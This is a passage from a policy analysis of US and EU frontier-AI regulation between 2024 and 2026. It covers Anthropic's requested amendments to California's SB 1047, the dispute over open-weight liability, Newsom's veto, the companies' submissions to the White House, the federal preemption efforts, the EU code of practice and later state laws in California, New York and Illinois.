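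Anthropic made the most detailed attempt to rewrite the bill. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee a letter headed "support if amended", saying it did not support the text as it stood. The company objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The July text required tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and the state could seek large penalties from a company whose precautions fell short.

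Anthropic thought it was too early for the state to set such standards because nobody knew yet which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted each developer to design and publish its own plan, and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. This would have made the bill close to a transparency law with liability attached.

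The legislature amended the bill in mid-August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request of 23 July | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties need harm or an imminent threat, but a court can still issue an injunction earlier | Partly adopted |
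| Leave the content of the safety plan to the company | The company chooses its precautions, but the law lists what the plan must cover | Partly adopted |
| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Included, with three related factors | Adopted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division and give the Government Operations Agency only the power to raise the thresholds | Division abolished, but the agency also issues guidance and binding rules for auditors | Partly adopted |
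| Delete the rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Deleted | Adopted |
| Delete the identity checks on cloud customers | Kept | Refused |
| Protect only whistleblowers who are direct employees and report problems with the plan | Protection stays broad, with lighter duties for contractors | Refused in the main |
| Expect less precise and repeatable tests | Developers record tests before release rather than specify them before training, but others must be able to repeat them | Partly adopted |
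| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million and a compute threshold, without the 10 percent rule | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of the weights, as a court remedy, with secure storage | The text no longer names deletion, but doesn't mention secure storage either | Partly adopted |
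| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
| Drop the catch-all harm and exclude US military and intelligence operations | Catch-all kept; the only exception is for direct conflicts with federal contracts | Refused |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Adopted, with full access for the attorney general | Adopted |

By this count, the legislature adopted four requests, partly adopted six and refused four, though the requests were not equally important. Amodei reached a similar verdict in his letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August. Anthropic (2024) placed the bill "halfway" between its own version and the original, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. Amodei was still worried about injunctions being issued before any harm occurred and about how the state might use its power over auditors.

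People soon summarised the letter as support. The bill's sponsors wrote that Anthropic considered it good on balance, which is close to what Amodei said, but he never asked Newsom to sign. Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature made every change the company requested, which the legislature didn't do. Fortune (2024) correctly reported that the company neither supported nor opposed the final bill. The article was less accurate in saying that developers would face punishment only if a model harmed the public, since an imminent threat was enough for a penalty.

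The evidence of influence is stronger here than for OpenAI's white paper in Brussels. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, and the $10 million figure for fine-tuning appears in Anthropic's letter. Other companies also asked for changes. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, went through the amendments one by one in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and credited the end of the pricing rule to feedback from start-ups as well as larger companies.

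### Who answers for a modified open model

The hardest dispute was over models that are safe when their developer releases them but that someone else later makes dangerous. The open-source organisations Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) raised this in a letter to Wiener on 8 August. They argued that developers of general-purpose tools should not have to vouch for what users do, and compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to type a ransom note.

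Anthropic had rejected a similar comparison in July. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's manufacturer for an attack a terrorist planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented it. But it argued that a developer can train a model to refuse, and so has a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. This argument is persuasive for closed models but weaker for open weights, since users can remove the refusals. Still, the developer knows this before publishing the weights and can test how dangerous the model becomes without refusals.

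The final text still held the original developer responsible, but only for harms that its model caused or materially enabled. Calvin said the original developer would not be liable if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also voided any contract term, including in a licence, that shifted liability for a violation onto users in exchange for access.

The bill also appears to have contained a drafting error. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million so, read literally, it excluded a copy that someone had stripped of its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarised in June had no such condition, so the drafters probably introduced the error when they added the $10 million threshold.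 The error might not have helped the original developer much, because its plan had to deal with all kinds of modification and its own model could still have materially enabled the harm.

The shutdown duty caused just as much alarm. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group that IBM and Meta launched, claimed in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that the duty would severely penalise open-source development. Wiener (2024) had already responded to this concern on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He said that the duty ended once a model left its developer's possession, and that he was considering new definitions after meeting people from the open-source community. The table compares these and related requests with the final text.

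| Request or complaint | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown duty for copies that others have downloaded | Applies only to models and derivatives that the developer controls | Adopted |
| Certainty for small developers who fine-tune open weights | No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and earlier fine-tuning by others doesn't count | Adopted |
| A clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" | Replaced with "reasonable care", a common standard in negligence law, and four factors for judging it | Partly adopted |
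| Reconsider the duty to find tests that can vouch for modified models | The tests need only take reasonable care, but must still cover modified models | Partly adopted |
| Don't make developers responsible for what users do | Responsibility stays, for harms that the model materially enabled | Refused in the main |
| A broader definition of open-source AI | No definition, and no exemption for open models | Refused |

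The changes helped people who build on open models more than companies that release the largest ones. After the vote, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of serious harm to the open-source ecosystem and asked Newsom to pursue alternatives.

### Whether the bill would have ended open release

In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng called the bill an attack on open source. Some critics went further and claimed that it would ban open release altogether. One way to test that claim is to consider a hypothetical company that trains a model with three times the computation of Llama 3.1, for $150 million, and wants to publish the weights.

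SB 1047 would have required a company to write and publish a safety plan before training a model. The plan would have had to explain how the company would test versions of the model that other people might make, including versions without safeguards. The company would also have had to secure the model's weights and be able to shut down its own copies.

After training a model, the developer would test it for critical harms. A sensible developer would include the kind of fine-tuning test that OpenAI ran voluntarily on gpt-oss a year later. The developer would also keep records of the tests, add what safeguards it could, and try to make the model's actions traceable. Tracing is difficult once people have downloaded the weights, but the bill asked for it only "to the extent reasonably possible".

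The company then has to decide whether an unreasonable risk remains. If even the retrained versions give an attacker little help beyond what a search engine or an existing model would provide, it can publish the model without prior approval. It doesn't have to shut down copies that other people control. It must send the attorney general a statement within 30 days and undergo yearly audits.

The company cannot monitor or cut off people who use downloaded weights. If the tests show that cheap fine-tuning enables the model to give real help with a biological weapon, the company would probably have to keep the weights private unless it can remove that ability.

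So the bill would not have ended open release. It did not cover Llama 3.1 or anything smaller, and for larger models it would have stopped only releases that the developer could not make reasonably safe. Wiener was also correct when he gave assurance that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements, but he left out how much those developers depend on a few very large open-weight models from companies that would soon cross the threshold.

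The critics had a better argument about results between these two. A court might review a company's judgment about "unreasonable risk" years later, after a disaster, and the bill did not cap damages. A company that gives its weights away earns little directly from them, so its lawyers might advise against a release that the law would have allowed, though nobody can say how often this would have happened.

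### The supporters' reply

On liability, Wiener mainly argued that it already existed. Under California law, anyone whose model causes harm can be sued, whatever the model's size, and a court would have to decide what reasonable care meant with little guidance. He argued that SB 1047 made the duty of care clearer. He had also rejected harsher ideas, including a state licence, automatic liability and a right for any member of the public to sue. The Assembly committee called basic risk assessments the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect, and noted that the developers already claimed to carry out similar procedures.

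On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They considered it feasible for frontier companies to test their most powerful models for severe risks. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names and relayed a breakdown of those who still worked for companies opposing the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They were a tiny share of those companies' staff, so their support is little evidence of general opinion there. But they knew how such testing worked, and they took some risk by signing against their employers' position.

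Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply once its models grew large enough, also endorsed the bill in a social media post, without asking for amendments. He called it a "tough call" but argued that the state should regulate AI like any other technology that poses a risk to the public, Fortune reported.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

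His stated reason was that the bill regulated models by size. Newsom (2024) argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He wanted evidence-based rules that could keep up with the technology.

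Newsom's reasoning doesn't match the central argument of any of the company letters. He rejected OpenAI's case outright, writing that California did have a role in national security risks from AI and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He did not mention open source or developers' liability, Meta's two main objections. Anthropic had defended the thresholds because they spared smaller companies. Newsom's call for adaptable rules resembles Amodei's letter, and his demand for evidence partly resembles Meta's complaint about missing benchmarks. His wish to regulate by use is closest to what IBM had told the US Senate in 2023.

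Newsom was right that the bill could not reach a cheap but dangerous model, since only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million threshold. But a lower threshold would have brought far more developers under the law, including many of the small open-source teams that critics of SB 1047 wanted to protect. Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and said he would have welcomed such comments while there was still time to amend it. The sponsors' release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, 2024), includes his reply and a statement from one sponsor blaming the tech industry's money and influence.

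Newsom's veto message contains the reasons he was willing to state publicly, but it cannot show how much lobbying influenced his decision. He had heard from companies, trade groups and members of his own party in Congress. In a letter of 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor bill by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047, a harsher judgment than Amodei had given Newsom in August 2024.

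## Federal preemption and the EU code of practice, 2025

Five weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Donald Trump won the presidential election, having promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. He repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending its requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best American ones. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Officials in Washington now talked less about required safety tests and more about laws that might hold American companies back.

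### What four companies asked the White House for

That month the White House's science office invited suggestions for an "AI Action Plan", and thousands of organisations and individuals responded. Meyer (2025) observed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the companies had strong views but didn't all want the same things. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI published their submissions in March. Meta did not publicise its own but gave a copy to the newsletter Platformer, which quoted from it in *America crafts an AI action plan*.

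Meta spent most of its submission on open weights. It argued that export controls on open models would stop the United States from competing and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard the world builds on. It also urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Platformer pointed out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta was also arguing against a restriction that did not exist, since the export rule Biden issued in January covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones.

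Anthropic (2025) asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" without specifying whether these included open ones. OpenAI (2025) called the choice between open and closed models a false one because the United States needed both. It wanted any controls on weights to balance protecting American intellectual property against spreading American models. Google did not discuss open weights.

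Anthropic came closest to asking for a government testing mandate. It wrote that developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the staff and computers to gather such evidence. It therefore wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and develop national security tests with the companies. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about such weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious.

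Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not have dangerous capabilities. The result showed that R1 did not refuse to answer, which is a weak measure of danger in an open-weight model because users can train refusals away.

In 2025, OpenAI wanted federal testing to be "purely voluntary". A single office, perhaps a remodelled AI Safety Institute, would test models and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies that took part would be protected from liability, including through exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. In 2023, by contrast, Altman had proposed making tests a condition for releasing a powerful model.

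Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also preferred voluntary evaluations. It proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, under which other countries would accept the results of tests a developer had done with its own government. This would save American companies from repeating tests abroad, but foreign governments would have to trust an American process that no law required.

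Published accounts of Meta's submission mention no request about testing. The closest thing to a Meta position is a submission to the White House from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include all four companies. The Forum said that the science of testing was still at an early stage and that the government should invest in it. It left open whether tests should be compulsory, and a joint submission is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

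OpenAI and Google both asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. OpenAI counted 781 state AI bills that year and argued that they helped China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The same difficulty would arise under a federal law, so this is an argument against mandatory rules in general. Meta complained that fragmented state rules raised costs and slowed innovation. Anthropic did not take a position on overriding state AI laws.

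### OpenAI's request on Chinese models

Cole McFaul, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described OpenAI's request for restrictions on Chinese models to GZERO Media (2025) as a call to ban the use of models trained in China. The wording in OpenAI's submission is narrower and rather ambiguous. The request appears in a chapter on export controls, where OpenAI suggested dividing countries into three tiers. Tier I would contain allies and other low-risk countries that commit to democratic principles for AI, and Tier III would contain China and a few countries aligned with it.

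OpenAI then listed security requirements that could protect American technology in Tier I data centres. One was a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's chips, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It is unclear whether OpenAI thought all Chinese models fit this description. OpenAI did not ask for a law against individuals downloading R1.

OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and compared the risk of building on its models to that of relying on Huawei. It argued that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm. It also warned about user data, which Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to hand over. The data concern applies to DeepSeek's own app and API, but a company that runs the downloaded weights on its own machines sends DeepSeek nothing. Hidden manipulation would be a danger in either case, but testers could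 look for it, and OpenAI proposed such tests. OpenAI also competed with DeepSeek and had an obvious interest in keeping a free alternative out of allied data centres.

### What the July plan took up

On 23 July 2025 Trump published the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* reproduced its section "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI" with comments. The White House valued open models because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and because many businesses and governments have sensitive data that they cannot send to one. It left the decision to release a model to the developer. To support open development, it recommended improving the financial market for computing power so that buyers could trade it like a commodity, at spot and forward prices, as Semafor reported.

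The table sets the plan beside what the companies had asked for in March.

| | Open weights | Government testing | State laws | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Both open and closed models needed | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Override those on frontier model security | Ban some from Tier I data centres; test for back doors |
| Anthropic | Restrict exports of certain weights | Keep the AI Safety Institute; require tests if evidence shows critical risk | No position | Test them like American models |
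| Google | Not discussed | Voluntary, with results accepted abroad | Override those on frontier models | No request |
| Meta | No export controls; more federal use | No reported request | Too fragmented and costly | A reason not to restrict American open models |
| July plan | Encourage them; developers decide on release | CAISI tests models in partnership with developers | Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when giving out AI funds | CAISI tests for censorship, propaganda and back doors |

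The AI Action Plan gave Meta the main thing it wanted, though FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide ‘geostrategic value,’ Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that it did not specifically encourage federal agencies to use open models. Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the plan "incredibly important". The plan also included the federal testing Anthropic wanted, but did not make testing mandatory. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan and claimed that many of its recommendations reflected the company's March submission, but the company still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

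OpenAI and Google got voluntary testing but not preemption, which an executive plan could not have given them. The White House also chose to test Chinese models rather than ban them. Much of the plan might have looked the same without any of the submissions, because Trump and Vance had announced its main aims before the companies wrote.

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress was meanwhile considering a much stronger measure against state laws. Axios (2025) reported that the trade group TechNet had asked the White House in March for a moratorium on state laws for frontier models. In May, House Republicans put a broader moratorium into Trump's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing any law regulating AI models or automated decision systems for ten years, with a few exceptions. The ban would have covered rules on hiring software, deepfakes and safety plans for frontier models,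 and the bill put no federal rules in their place. The House passed the bill on 22 May by a single vote.

The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. The report relied partly on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a signed letter. It fits what Google published in March, though Google asked for preemption only for frontier models, along with a national framework. At Microsoft, however, chief scientist Eric Horvitz publicly warned that a lack of regulation would hold the field back.

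Altman told the Senate in early May, a few days before the House text appeared, that complying with 50 sets of state rules would be very difficult and that he preferred a single light federal framework. His testimony is good evidence that OpenAI favoured preemption, but not that it endorsed the House version.

Dario Amodei objected to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a New York Times essay on 5 June. He sympathised with the worry about inconsistent state laws but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", because AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. He argued that without a federal plan, it would stop states from acting and leave no national policy as a backstop.

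As an alternative, Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard. Frontier developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and disclose how they were reducing the risks. He was willing to let the standard replace state laws, provided it was in place first. So Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted preemption in principle but disagreed about what the federal government had to offer in return. As a transparency law, Amodei's proposal would also have required less than the California testing bill that Anthropic had helped rewrite.

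In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican who led the effort, tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that regulated AI would have risked losing funds. He then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day and proposed removing the ban altogether. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

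Opposition to preemption was weaker than the lopsided vote suggests, because Cruz and other Republicans who wanted preemption in some form voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the vote showed that a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them could not attract a reliable majority, even in a Republican Senate. Meta continued to press the issue in September, when its spokesperson Rachel Holland complained of poorly crafted state proposals that could hurt the country in its race with China, and put the number of proposals that year at 1,100, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025).

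### The December order and the March framework

Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill late in the year and failed again. On 11 December Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that have them ineligible for some broadband funding. He also ordered the Federal Trade Commission to explain when consumer protection law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

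The order could threaten states but could not repeal their laws. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that federal preemption would need an act of Congress. To win a lawsuit against a state, the administration would have to persuade a judge that a particular state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and Congress had passed hardly any AI laws. The administration was also slow. Three steps due on 11 March 2026, including the list of onerous laws and the commission's guidance, were still incomplete or unannounced in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

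On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that the order had called for. The White House recommended that Congress override state laws that regulate AI development or punish developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep other powers, such as enforcing general laws that protect children and deciding how their own agencies use AI. It advised against a new federal regulator and did not propose mandatory tests before release.

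This was close to what OpenAI and Google had requested a year earlier, and its rule on misuse by others closely resembled Google's. Google had argued in its submission that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers, because whoever has the most control over a step should be responsible for it. That principle would particularly help developers of open-weight models, and it would have ruled out the responsibility for users' misuse that SB 1047 placed on developers.

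### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 had used the same compute threshold but also included a cost threshold.

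Developers would have had to take part and, on request, hand over information that could include the model's weights and training data. The department would have tested for dangers such as loss of human control and use of the model as a weapon, partly through classified tests and simulated attacks. A company that deployed a covered model without complying would have faced a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill had no exemption for open-weight models.

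The bill's ban on deployment applied to companies that did not take part in the programme or meet its demands. The bill did not set a score that a model had to reach, so the department would have had much less power to block models than a licensing agency has. Instead, the bill would have required the department to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress within about a year.

None of the frontier labs appears to have published a position on the bill, and their March submissions are only a rough guide to their views on it. OpenAI wanted testing to be voluntary, whereas the bill would have made it mandatory. Anthropic accepted a requirement if there was evidence of critical risk, but it is unclear whether it would have supported this programme, which included access to weights and daily fines. The bill did not reach a vote in 2025.

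### Europe's code of practice

The EU already had a law that required testing, and in 2025 it had to tell developers how to comply. On 10 July the European Commission published a code of practice written by independent experts after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, but the duties behind it are not. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last of these applies only to models with systemic risk under the AI Act. A company that follows the safety chapter must do the following:

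1. Write a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. Look for risks from the model, which must always include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.
3. Test the model for these risks and normally bring in independent evaluators as well. It can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and cannot find qualified ones.
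4. Compare the results with its own criteria, and hold back the model if the risk is not acceptable.
5. Give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market.
6. Report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Under the code, the company sets its own acceptable level of risk, as it would have under SB 1047, but it must explain its choice to a regulator that has the technical staff to question it. The company must also strongly protect the model's weights against theft until it deletes or publishes them.

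Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code. But Google warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. A week before the code appeared, Mistral's Arthur Mensch and other European business leaders had asked for a two-year pause on major parts of the Act. The signatures show that the companies preferred the code to the alternatives available under a law already in force. They are not evidence that OpenAI or Google wanted a similar law in the United States, where both had just asked for voluntary testing.

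Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the testing duties. That choice was consistent with Musk's support for SB 1047. xAI considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The Act still required it to show in another way that it was meeting its transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign. Kaplan wrote on 18 July that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also expected it to slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. His statement did not specify which measures he meant. The requirement for outside evaluators may be an example, since the Act requires evaluation but does not require outsiders to do it. However, a voluntary code cannot add to a company's legal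 duties, and by refusing it Meta gave up an accepted way of proving compliance with the Act, which applied to its models either way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall models. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the oldest Llama models have had more time than new releases.

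### OpenAI opens up and Meta hesitates

In the same year, OpenAI and Meta each moved away from the release policy it was known for. OpenAI had not published the weights of a major language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after R1 came out, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, though he said not all of his colleagues agreed. At the end of March he announced an open-weight model, which he then delayed twice, the second time for more safety tests.

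OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, 13 days after the White House plan. It had announced the decision almost four months before the plan, so the plan can't have prompted it. Competition from DeepSeek is a more likely cause, given the timing of Altman's remark, but OpenAI also had a political reason. In March it had told the White House that open American models would help other countries build on American technology. OpenAI kept its best model, GPT-5, closed when it came out two days after gpt-oss.

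Meta, by contrast, promised more caution. In February 2025 it published a safety policy, the Frontier AI Framework, under which it would not release a model it rated "high" risk until it had reduced the danger, and would stop developing one it rated "critical". Mark Zuckerberg had argued in 2024 that open models were safer, but in an essay on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

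The essay did not announce an end to open releases, and a spokesperson said that Meta's position on open source had not changed. Safety may not have been the only consideration, since Meta was then spending heavily to recruit researchers and had more to lose by giving its results to rivals. Zuckerberg's caution was consistent with Meta's request to the White House that developers be free to publish their weights, since the same freedom allowed Meta to keep its strongest models to itself.

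## State bills on safety plans, liability and audits, 2025 to 2026

States wrote the first American laws on frontier models because Congress could not agree on a federal standard or on a ban on state standards. The early laws told companies to publish their safety plans. By mid-2026 some legislators also wanted outsiders to check that companies followed the plans, and the Massachusetts Senate wanted outsiders to test the models as well. OpenAI and Anthropic each supported several of these bills but disagreed about how extensive the checks should be.

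### California's SB 53

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener tried again in January 2025 with a modest bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster. In June, an expert group that Newsom had convened after the veto recommended more transparency from developers. Wiener then added requirements that developers publish safety plans, report incidents and, from 2030, undergo yearly outside audits. Legislators removed the audit requirement in early September, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

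The law applies in full to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must do the following:

1. Publish and follow a plan that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, how it reduces them and how it protects its weights from theft.
2. Publish a report when it releases a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments.
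3. Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.
4. Send the same office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
5. Let employees report dangers without retaliation.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so a company with a weak plan can comply by following that plan and describing it honestly.

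Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days after lawmakers removed the bill's audit requirement. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. In an August letter to Newsom that did not name the bill, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with a federal office such as CAISI. The law partly met this request by allowing the state to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports in place of its own. After Newsom signed the bill, a Meta spokesperson called the law a positive step.

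SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers publishing the weights. The revenue threshold exempts small open-weight developers from most of the duties, but a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold still has to publish basic facts about it and report incidents.

### New York's RAISE Act

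New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have covered some models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have made it harder for developers to avoid the law by copying a large model into a smaller one.

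Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that month that the company had taken no position on the bill, but he worried about vague definitions and large fines for minor technical violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, replaced a threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Hochul signed the bill. Opponents of the law later spent heavily against its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

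New York's signed law kept one stricter rule from the original bill, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to keep their ownership filings with the state up to date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. Open-weight developers got no exemption in New York either, but they benefited from the removal of the release ban because they cannot withdraw a released model if a court later objects.

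### Illinois's liability shield

In spring 2026 the Illinois legislature considered two very different bills. One, SB 3444, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for a "critical harm" if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion, including harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

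SB 3444 would have barred negligence claims only for the worst disasters, so a company could have owed damages for an accident that injured ten people but not for one that killed a thousand.

One of the other ways to qualify, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, was for the developer to sign an agreement with a federal agency. Under the agreement, the agency would get access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, the developer would help it assess cyber and biological risks, and the government could publish information about its evaluations of released models. The developer then had to certify its compliance to the Illinois attorney general.

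OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Wired first reported in April. The federal route resembles OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House, which offered voluntary testing in return for protection from liability. Anthropic said good transparency legislation had to make companies accountable, which matched its position in the SB 1047 debate, when it accepted liability for poor safety plans.

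OpenAI had a reasonable case that companies can follow a clear standard more easily than a court's judgment years later. But a published report contains only a company's own claims about its precautions, and SB 3444 would have protected a company that was careless but not reckless. That protection would have been especially valuable to open-weight developers, whose main complaint about SB 1047 was that they might be held responsible for copies of their models they no longer controlled.

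### Illinois's audit law

The legislature passed the other bill, SB 315. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and her colleagues announced it on 13 May, and the Senate approved it on 21 May by 52 votes to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The House passed it on 27 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Most of its requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin in 2028.

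| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

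Ryan (2026) explained in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures that the law requires. An auditor can therefore approve a company whose model is dangerous, if the company did everything it had promised. An article that the forum SoylentNews reposted described the audit more broadly, as independent safety testing of frontier models.

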